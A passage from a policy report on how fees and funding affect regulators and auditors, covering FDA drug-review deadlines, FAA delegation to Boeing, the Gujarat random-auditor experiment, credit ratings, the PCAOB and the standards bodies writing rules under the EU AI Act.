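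Riskier drugs could be bunched near the deadline even if nobody rushed. Reviewers take longer over a drug with awkward evidence, so it's more likely than an easy one to reach the deadline. A drug approved long after the deadline has often been through a second round of review, in which the company had time to fix problems. The study's controls probably capture only part of these effects.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reran the analysis with a cleaned data set and additional controls and found the link between deadlines and safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so this was partly the agency defending itself, but Carpenter's first data set did contain errors. A 2026 review of research on FDA decisions, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, still describes the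 link as potential.

### Money or deadline?

Congress introduced the fees and the deadlines together, so their effects are hard to separate. The 1997 renewal helps a little, because it shortened the deadline for standard drugs from twelve months to ten while companies kept paying fees. The rush of approvals also moved to the tenth month, which fee income alone would not explain.

Regulators also hurry when no fee is at stake. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, without any explicit quota or incentive. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, they found that 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more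 adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The economists suggest that regulators are trying to meet internal targets before the month or year ends.

A deadline can probably do harm even when no money depends on it. At the FDA, though, much of the pressure to meet deadlines came from money, because the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff if it missed its goals. This link between deadlines and income looks like the hardest part of the American arrangement to defend. The fees could pay for just as many reviewers if Congress set the deadlines itself and the agency's income did not depend on meeting them.

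The fees also paid for more staff. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, which should have made reviews better as well as quicker. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the first fee acts had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn had cost no more than 56,000 life-years. Even if Carpenter is right about the last two months before a deadline, patients as a whole may have benefited from the fees. None of these studies shows whether fee income by itself makes the FDA more willing to approve a drug.

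### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) depends on companies even more than the FDA does. Fees have supplied roughly nine-tenths of its budget in recent years, and the EU has paid most of the rest. (EASA, the aviation agency, also gets more than half of its income from fees.)

The European drug industry has less to bargain with than the American one, because the EU regulation that sets the European Medicines Agency's fees doesn't expire every five years. The regulation bases those fees on the estimated cost of the work. Another EU law gives the agency 210 days to reach a scientific opinion, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. Companies lobby over both laws, but they don't negotiate promises from the agency in return for renewing its income.

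Experts from national drug agencies do most of the EMA's assessment work, and their agencies receive a share of the fees for it. The European Commission, not the EMA, then grants or refuses the authorisation. The Commission has no fee income at stake, but it almost always follows the EMA's advice, so this is a modest safeguard. The December figure includes EU approvals, so the European system does not necessarily prevent rushed decisions.

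### When the manufacturer's own staff certify

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) charges American manufacturers no fee for certifying a new aircraft type. It is funded by taxes and yearly appropriations. Because its staff is limited, it delegates certification work to manufacturers' own employees, who act on the agency's behalf. The manufacturers pay these employees' salaries, so the industry still covers part of the cost of certification.

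Boeing has held such an authorisation since 2009. It selected employees who could determine, on the FAA's behalf, that a design or part met the rules. The FAA had previously appointed individual engineers at the company and dealt with them directly. Under the new arrangement, the employees Boeing selected answered to Boeing managers, who dealt with the agency. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 who worked in Boeing's unit.

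Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within four seconds.

In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session, and had called the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and some 29% worried about what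 would happen if they reported it.

Boeing had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, alleging that two of its technical pilots had misled the officials who decide on training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year.

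Other official reviewers were less critical of delegation. An international panel of aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure in October 2019, but a committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded three months later that the system was sound and that the FAA could not manage without it. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on safety questions, including the protection of the 787 from lightning. Delegation does not explain those decisions, and Boeing did not pay the managers, so a regulator can evidently grow close to a company without depending on its fees.

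Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person Boeing picks for the unit, and it can fine managers who interfere with unit members' work. Manufacturers must disclose systems that change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, a check that MCAS should have undergone.

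The law left the certifying staff on Boeing's payroll. A panel of experts set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. As long as Boeing employs the certifiers, the FAA can restrict this power but not fully remove it.

Delegation has since expanded again. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval of each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency returned the job entirely to Boeing in July 2026 because both sets of inspectors had been reaching similar findings.

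The alternating weeks were a sensible experiment, and most regulators do less before they delegate. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their work with that of its own inspectors, and they may behave differently once the comparison ends. The experiment also covered only finished aircraft. The MCAS fault was in the design, so every 737 MAX that matched its approved design had it. The FAA says its inspectors will now have more time to look for defects earlier in production.

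### The case for fees, tested

Supporters of fees say that fees let an authority grow with its workload, and the FAA's history supports their case. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told the Senate that ending the delegation of certification work to manufacturers would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FDA spends close to that amount on drug review each year, and drug companies pay most of it. Aircraft makers could presumably pay for the FAA to take over much of the certification work they now do on its behalf, although hiring thousands of engineers away from them would be slow.

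Fee income does not automatically produce more reviewers. The formula for the FDA's fees includes an adjustment for growing workload, but by the end of fiscal 2025 the main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts created under it. Unspent fees meanwhile rose from $297 million to $414 million. Fee income also did not protect the agency as a whole from government cuts. The government eliminated about 3,500 FDA posts in April 2025, according to the medical review *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. Drug review was less affected than that figure suggests, as the staff time spent on it across the agency grew by 3% that year, though it fell slightly in the main drug centre.

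It also seems fair that companies should pay for checks on products they profit from, as a polluter pays for cleaning up. The principle is strongest when the fee reflects the cost of the check. The FDA already waives fees for some small companies and charges half for an application that needs no clinical data, and both policies are easy to justify. The proposed discount for American trials doesn't reflect cost, because a trial in Ohio is no cheaper to review than one in Australia. The same draft would restrict the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States. Both changes would turn the fee from a charge for a service into a tool of industrial policy.

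The claim that fees free a regulator from budget fights is the weakest, at least in the American case. Congress has to specify the amount of the drug fees in each year's appropriations, and the need to renew the fees every five years adds a larger risk. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the fees with largely ending the delay in bringing new drugs to Americans, and warns that the FDA loses its authority to collect them if Congress misses the renewal deadline.

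In 2022, Congress renewed the fees only in the last days of September, and the FDA had to plead with companies to pay as soon as possible while it drew on its reserves, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*. Many companies paid on time, but the request was still awkward because the FDA was reviewing their drugs. The EMA has less reason to make such a request because its fee law is permanent.

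## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they judge

A company that needs a financial audit, a credit rating or a safety certificate can often choose among private firms and pays the one it picks, whereas a drug company that fears a refusal cannot take its application to a rival of the FDA. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe such issuer-pays arrangements in markets from food safety to carbon offsets. In every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

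### When honesty pays

An auditor who discovers a serious fault may lose money either way. An honest report may drive the client to a competitor, so that the auditor loses the client's future fees, F. Call the probability of this s. A lenient report may lead to a penalty, P, if someone discovers it, with probability d. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if

dP > sF

Suppose, using invented figures, that a client pays €100,000 a year and would stay for ten more years, so the future fees (F) total €1 million. An honest report carries a 30% risk of losing the client, and a lenient one carries a 5% risk of a €2 million penalty. An honest report therefore costs the auditor an average of €300,000, and a lenient one €100,000.

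| Reform | Expected cost of honesty (sF) | Expected cost of leniency (dP) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €300,000 | €100,000 | No |
| Random assignment lowers s to 5% | €50,000 | €100,000 | Yes |
| Repeat inspections raise d to 20% | €300,000 | €400,000 | Yes |
| Liability raises P to €7 million | €300,000 | €350,000 | Yes |

Any one of these reforms is enough with these figures, but each has limits. Random assignment stops the client from dismissing the auditor, but the auditor then depends on whoever makes the assignments. Repeat inspections work only while someone pays for them and the inspectors stay honest. Liability beyond what the auditor owns adds no deterrence, because a firm worth €2 million loses no more from a €7 million judgment than from a €2 million one.

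The model leaves out the cost of the audit. Proper checks cost more than careless ones, so a badly paid auditor may never find the fault. The model also treats an audit firm as one person, although the partner who would lose the client is often not the one who would pay the penalty.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier plants since 1996. Plants hired and paid the auditors, and the regulator rarely followed up. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report, but a plant could reportedly still buy a report for $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

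Duflo and colleagues tested a different system with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They put about half of these, chosen at random, under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough for proper measurements at an average plant and a small profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
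- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particles from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

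The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants faced the most serious penalties if auditors reported honestly, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where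 it was below one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the average, and capping the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell for a year, then jumped when auditors were offered bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. But all the auditors under those rules were offered the bonuses at the same time, so something else may have caused the jump.

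The parts probably depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing figures. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract clients. At the old fee, randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements. Even the new fee was not generous, since auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant for work that cost about 26,000 rupees more.

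The researchers tentatively put the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, using rough estimates of the harm from pollution. They raised the money for the central pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or public funds. Two years was too short to tell whether auditors or plants would eventually corrupt the people repeating the readings.

### Assigning auditors elsewhere

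In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state, and in 2025 India's environment ministry included it in national rules for environmental auditors. The evidence that it reduces pollution still comes from the two-year trial.

More checking sometimes has a smaller effect. In a parallel experiment with the same regulator, published in 2018, the four economists doubled the rate of official inspections at some plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were random and found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator targeted itself.

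Under a 2018 South Korean law, a listed company that has chosen its own financial auditor for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three, although it still pays the auditor. The country had earlier assigned auditors to some troubled companies. Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found in 2009 that those companies made less use than others of accounting adjustments that can inflate reported profits. Troubled companies differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

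The European Union instead limits how long an auditor can keep a client. Since 2016 most listed companies have had to change audit firms after ten years, or later if they hold a tender. In the model this lowers F, because an auditor in its ninth year has little left to lose from that client. But Gujarat had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. An auditor who must soon leave one client may still want a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

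### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang and two colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings in a 2012 study. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. They rose most where the expected fee was high or the borrower weak, as the incentive model would predict.

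Before the financial crisis, a few large banks brought credit rating agencies a steady supply of securities built from mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that was refused a top rating by one agency could go to another. The official US inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating that year later lost it.

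In ratings shopping, an issuer consults several agencies and publishes only the best rating. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found in 2009 that securities rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which is consistent with ratings shopping. But in 2013 John Griffin and two colleagues found that top-rated collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of other debts) defaulted more often when both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated them than when only one had. The agencies had raised ratings above what their own models produced when a competitor was more lenient. Making issuers disclose every preliminary rating would expose shopping, but it would not stop agencies from lowering their standards to match each other.

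Conflicts of interest do not fully explain the failure, since agencies, banks and many investors all underestimated how far American house prices could fall. But an earlier study that Duflo and colleagues cite found that one agency's monitoring staff judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, so the agency could apparently have published better ratings than it did.

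In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate such securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the system. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay $864 million. These penalties came too late to influence anyone who approved a rating in 2006.

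### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French implant manufacturer, chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. PIP secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and several hundred thousand women worldwide received its implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. A court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, in 2013.

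TÜV Rheinland visited the implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants checked. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits, but purchase records might have shown that the company was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

The PIP case is weaker evidence against having companies pay their own auditors than the credit ratings are. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, and a randomly assigned auditor would probably have missed the fraud too if it had announced its visits and never looked at the books. Still, a certifier that competes for clients has little reason to be more intrusive than the rules require.

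In a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court rejected her claim that June, but in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In May 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. For more than a decade, therefore, a certifier could not know how large a penalty it risked, which weakened liability as a deterrent.

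The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices. A lead auditor generally may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must tell a new one about earlier refusals or withdrawn applications. These rules make violations more likely to be caught and make it harder to shop for a lenient notified body, but manufacturers still choose and pay the body that certifies them. The stricter rules also caused delays, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for older devices to as late as 2028 because notified bodies lacked the capacity to certify them in time.

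### Ship classification societies

Classification societies check whether a ship's hull and machinery meet their technical rules. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, began in London in 1760 as a service for insurers and merchants who wanted to know which ships were sound. Shipowners now choose and pay the society, much as bond issuers now pay for the ratings that investors used to buy.

Classification societies also work for governments. The state where a ship is registered must make sure the ship meets international safety rules, and many states delegate the surveys to these societies. One society can inspect a ship for both its owner's class certificate and the government's safety certificates, with the owner paying for both. The government should be the stricter client, but a government competing for registrations may not want a society that drives owners away.

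The tanker *Erika*, registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The year before, its owner had switched its classification society from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others of pollution. They fined RINA €175,000 and held it jointly liable for about €200 million in damages.

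Societies have often escaped liability elsewhere. In 1995 Britain's highest court ruled that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost after its surveyor had let a cracked ship sail. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in the United States over the *Prestige* oil spill of 2002 and lost in 2012. Societies have also claimed the immunity of the states they work for, as RINA did after a Panamanian ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that such immunity did not protect a society unless it had used sovereign powers.

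The industry has dealt with shopping more directly than the rating agencies did. Societies in the main international association, which cover more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, must obtain a ship's records and details of any outstanding repairs from its previous society before accepting it. The European Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its turnover or withdraw the recognition it needs to work for EU governments. Port inspections also produce an outside record of how many of a society's ships are found to be unsafe.

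### The American audit board

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to replace a system in which accounting firms reviewed each other. Listed companies and brokers must fund the board through yearly fees. The fees for 2026 total $306.0 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). Larger companies pay more, and none can reduce its share by changing auditors.

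The board inspects audit firms every year if they have 100 or more listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, then check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They publish serious deficiencies, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

Inspections seem to make auditors stricter. Some foreign governments used to block the board's inspections, so a 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of US-listed foreign companies who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

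Kalkar and colleagues use the board's mandatory fee as a template for a pooled fund to pay AI evaluators, but the board's fee pays only the inspectors. A company's audit committee still chooses its auditor, and the company pays the auditor's bill. In the model, the board raises d and P but does not change s. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe found in 2022 that audit offices that had reported weaknesses in clients' financial controls grew more slowly afterwards, so an auditor can still lose business by being honest. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of compulsory auditor rotation when Congress was writing the 2002 law, but Congress left it out.

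### The board in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board as part of a tax bill, but the Senate dropped the provision. The SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget, then removed four of the five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and the fee by 18.4%. The SEC's chairman said that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The fee makes the board independent of any single company but does not protect it from the SEC.

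Enforcement slowed after the previous chair left in July 2025. The board completed 28 cases against auditors that year before she left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. A departing chair may hurry to finish cases, so these figures probably exaggerate the slowdown.

Meanwhile, inspection results improved considerably. The table shows the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

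| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For the Big Four together, the rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. It also suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that the board or the SEC removed findings at the firms' request. Firms can challenge a draft report in private. The four reports all had the same date a year earlier, but this time they were dated from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last.

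Some of the improvement is probably real. The rates were already falling under the old board, and preliminary findings in 2025 also suggested improvement. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence than the Big Four, also improved. But inspectors choose most audits by risk, so a change in how they choose could also lower the rate. Audit regulators worldwide found problems in 35% of inspected audits in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). The regulators' methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the figures don't suggest a large worldwide improvement in audit quality.

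Logothetis wants inspectors to rely more on firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could let the board inspect more audits, but it would give firms some influence over where inspectors look. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. In August it planned to close its office for investors' interests, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). It also strengthened enforcement by creating five specialist units in November, according to Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026).

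### The case for letting companies choose

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that an auditor's signature is worth money only while people trust it. In 1990 the American judge Frank Easterbrook rejected a claim that an accounting firm had joined in a client's fraud, reasoning that no single client's fees could justify the damage to the firm's reputation. Choosing its own auditor also lets a company find one who knows its industry. Duflo and colleagues accept part of this case, suggesting that assignments in fields like financial auditing might have to last longer than a year because auditors need time to learn a client's books.

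Reputation does have some effect. The Japanese audit firm ChuoAoyama lost about a quarter of its clients after regulators suspended it in 2006 over a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan, who studied the case, note that auditors in Japan had little to fear from lawsuits, so reputation is a likely explanation for the losses. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more.

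But concern for its reputation did not keep Arthur Andersen honest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Andersen's work for Enron as a warning about evaluators who depend on AI companies for money. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for services other than auditing. That was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so by Easterbrook's reasoning Andersen should have been strict. But Enron was a very important client for the Houston partners who handled its account. The firm collapsed in 2002, and its thousands of other employees suffered for a decision they had no part in.

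Competition among assessors often makes them more lenient. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as the rating agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. In a 2013 study of vehicle emissions tests in New York State, Victor Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. In nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did.

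The value of letting a company choose its auditor seems to depend on why it wants the certificate. A company raising money from sceptical investors gains from an auditor they trust, and may pay extra for a strict one. A driver who needs a pass to keep a car on the road gains nothing from a strict garage, and a Gujarat textile mill gained nothing from an accurate pollution report. When the law requires a certificate and accepts one from any licensed firm, most customers will want it cheaply and without trouble. Compulsory certification therefore weakens the market's reward for honest auditing, and lawmakers who impose it need to replace that reward with random assignment, repeat inspections or liability.

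## Who pays for standards and who writes them

Random assignment and repeat readings can make an auditor honest, but even an honest audit only confirms that a company meets the standard, however weak it is. Private associations write many of the standards that certifiers use, and they rely on experts whose employers often have to comply with those standards.

### Fees, sales and royalties

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, get most of their money from members' fees and sales of standards. The table gives 2024 figures from ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* and 2025 figures from IEC (2026), in millions of Swiss francs.

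| Income | ISO, 2024 | IEC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' fees | 22.6 (45%) | 13.2 (37%) |
| Sales and royalties | 22.0 (44%) | 17.2 (48%) |
| Certification systems | none | 5.2 (14%) |
| Funded projects and other income | 5.3 (11%) | 0.5 (1%) |
| Total | 49.9 | 36.1 |

Both organisations let their national members sell standards at home in return for royalties. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) cites ISO's royalties as an example of how a new AI body could reduce the costs its members bear. The IEC also pays royalties to its members. These came to CHF 11.8 million in 2025, nearly 90% of what the members paid in dues, so national bodies also have a financial reason to keep charging for standards.

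ISO is in better financial health than the IEC. ISO made a net surplus of CHF 3.6 million in 2025, according to the Japanese Standards Association, while the IEC had its third operating loss in a row. The IEC's reserves have fallen from CHF 49.2 million to CHF 39.7 million since 2021.

The European standards bodies CEN, which covers general products, and CENELEC, which covers electrical products, leave the sale of standards to their national members. Their income comes from members' fees and from grants from the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association.

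ISO and the IEC get their income from so many sources that no customer or member can easily use money to pressure them. Unpaid US dues could stop the OPCW's work, but neither ISO nor the IEC depends that heavily on one member. Companies have more influence through the staff they lend to help write standards than through money.

### The experts' time

The IEC has 157 employees, and some 30,000 outside experts write its standards. The IEC does not pay these experts, but in most cases their employers do. If each expert gave two days a year, at an assumed CHF 800 a day, their time would be worth CHF 48 million, which is more than the IEC's entire income. Active committee members give far more than two days.

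An IEC standard takes almost 33 months to develop on average, and an ISO standard about 30. Anyone who wants to influence the text has to keep attending meetings for most of that time. A large manufacturer can treat the cost as a business expense, but a charity or a small firm has to take the money from its other work.

At ISO, a national member usually proposes a new standard. Two-thirds of the committee members voting must agree, and at least four or five must promise to provide experts. A working group then writes the draft, and national members have twelve weeks to vote on it. Not counting abstentions, the draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, members vote again under the same thresholds.

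CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps but give larger countries more weight. Their members must also adopt each European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

Individuals write the text of a standard, and by the time countries vote on it, it is hard to rewrite. Each country usually decides its vote through a national committee, which also consists largely of volunteers. A multinational company can have employees on several of these committees at once.

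Poorer countries have less say at every stage. Each of the IEC's 89 full members has one vote, whatever its size. Another 78 countries are affiliates, which pay no dues and can adopt many standards for free but cannot vote on them. Even a full member gets little from its vote if it cannot afford to send experts to the working group. World Trade Organization rules nevertheless require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. ISO spent CHF 2.7 million on capacity-building in 2024, about 5% of its budget.

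### How a private text acquires legal force

Who pays for standards and who writes them matters more because EU law relies on them. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, a body such as CEN or CENELEC writes it, and the Commission then reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

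A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but few want to, because they would have to justify every point themselves.

The EU's AI Act leaves many details to standards. Under the Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their remaining risks must be "acceptable". The EU gave much of the job of deciding what these terms mean in practice to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.

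A standard can determine whether an outsider examines a product. The maker of a biometric system may do its own assessment if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

In 2016, in a case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor how private bodies write them. Seven Commission officials now observe JTC 21's work. They explain the law to the experts but do not vote or draft, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

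The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard and write its own "common specifications" instead, but the threat of refusal weakens as a legal deadline approaches. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any such specifications, so a refusal would have left companies with nothing to follow.

### Who sits on the AI committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies and less than a tenth from civil society. The Commission cites a survey from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

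Both counts could be right, since a self-employed consultant with corporate clients might be classed as independent in one and as a business representative in the other. Outsiders cannot check the counts because the survey results are on an online platform that requires a login, the membership list does not show employers, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission has no official statistics.

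Member counts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to the first AI standard from the beginning. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work.

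These four organisations depend on EU grants. On average, Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for standards work in every field, from toys to lifts. The trade unions' share might pay for three or four specialists. According to the Commission, the grants cover most of the organisations' costs, but the organisations still struggle with the length of the standardisation process, a shortage of skills and the way European and national bodies govern themselves.

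The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

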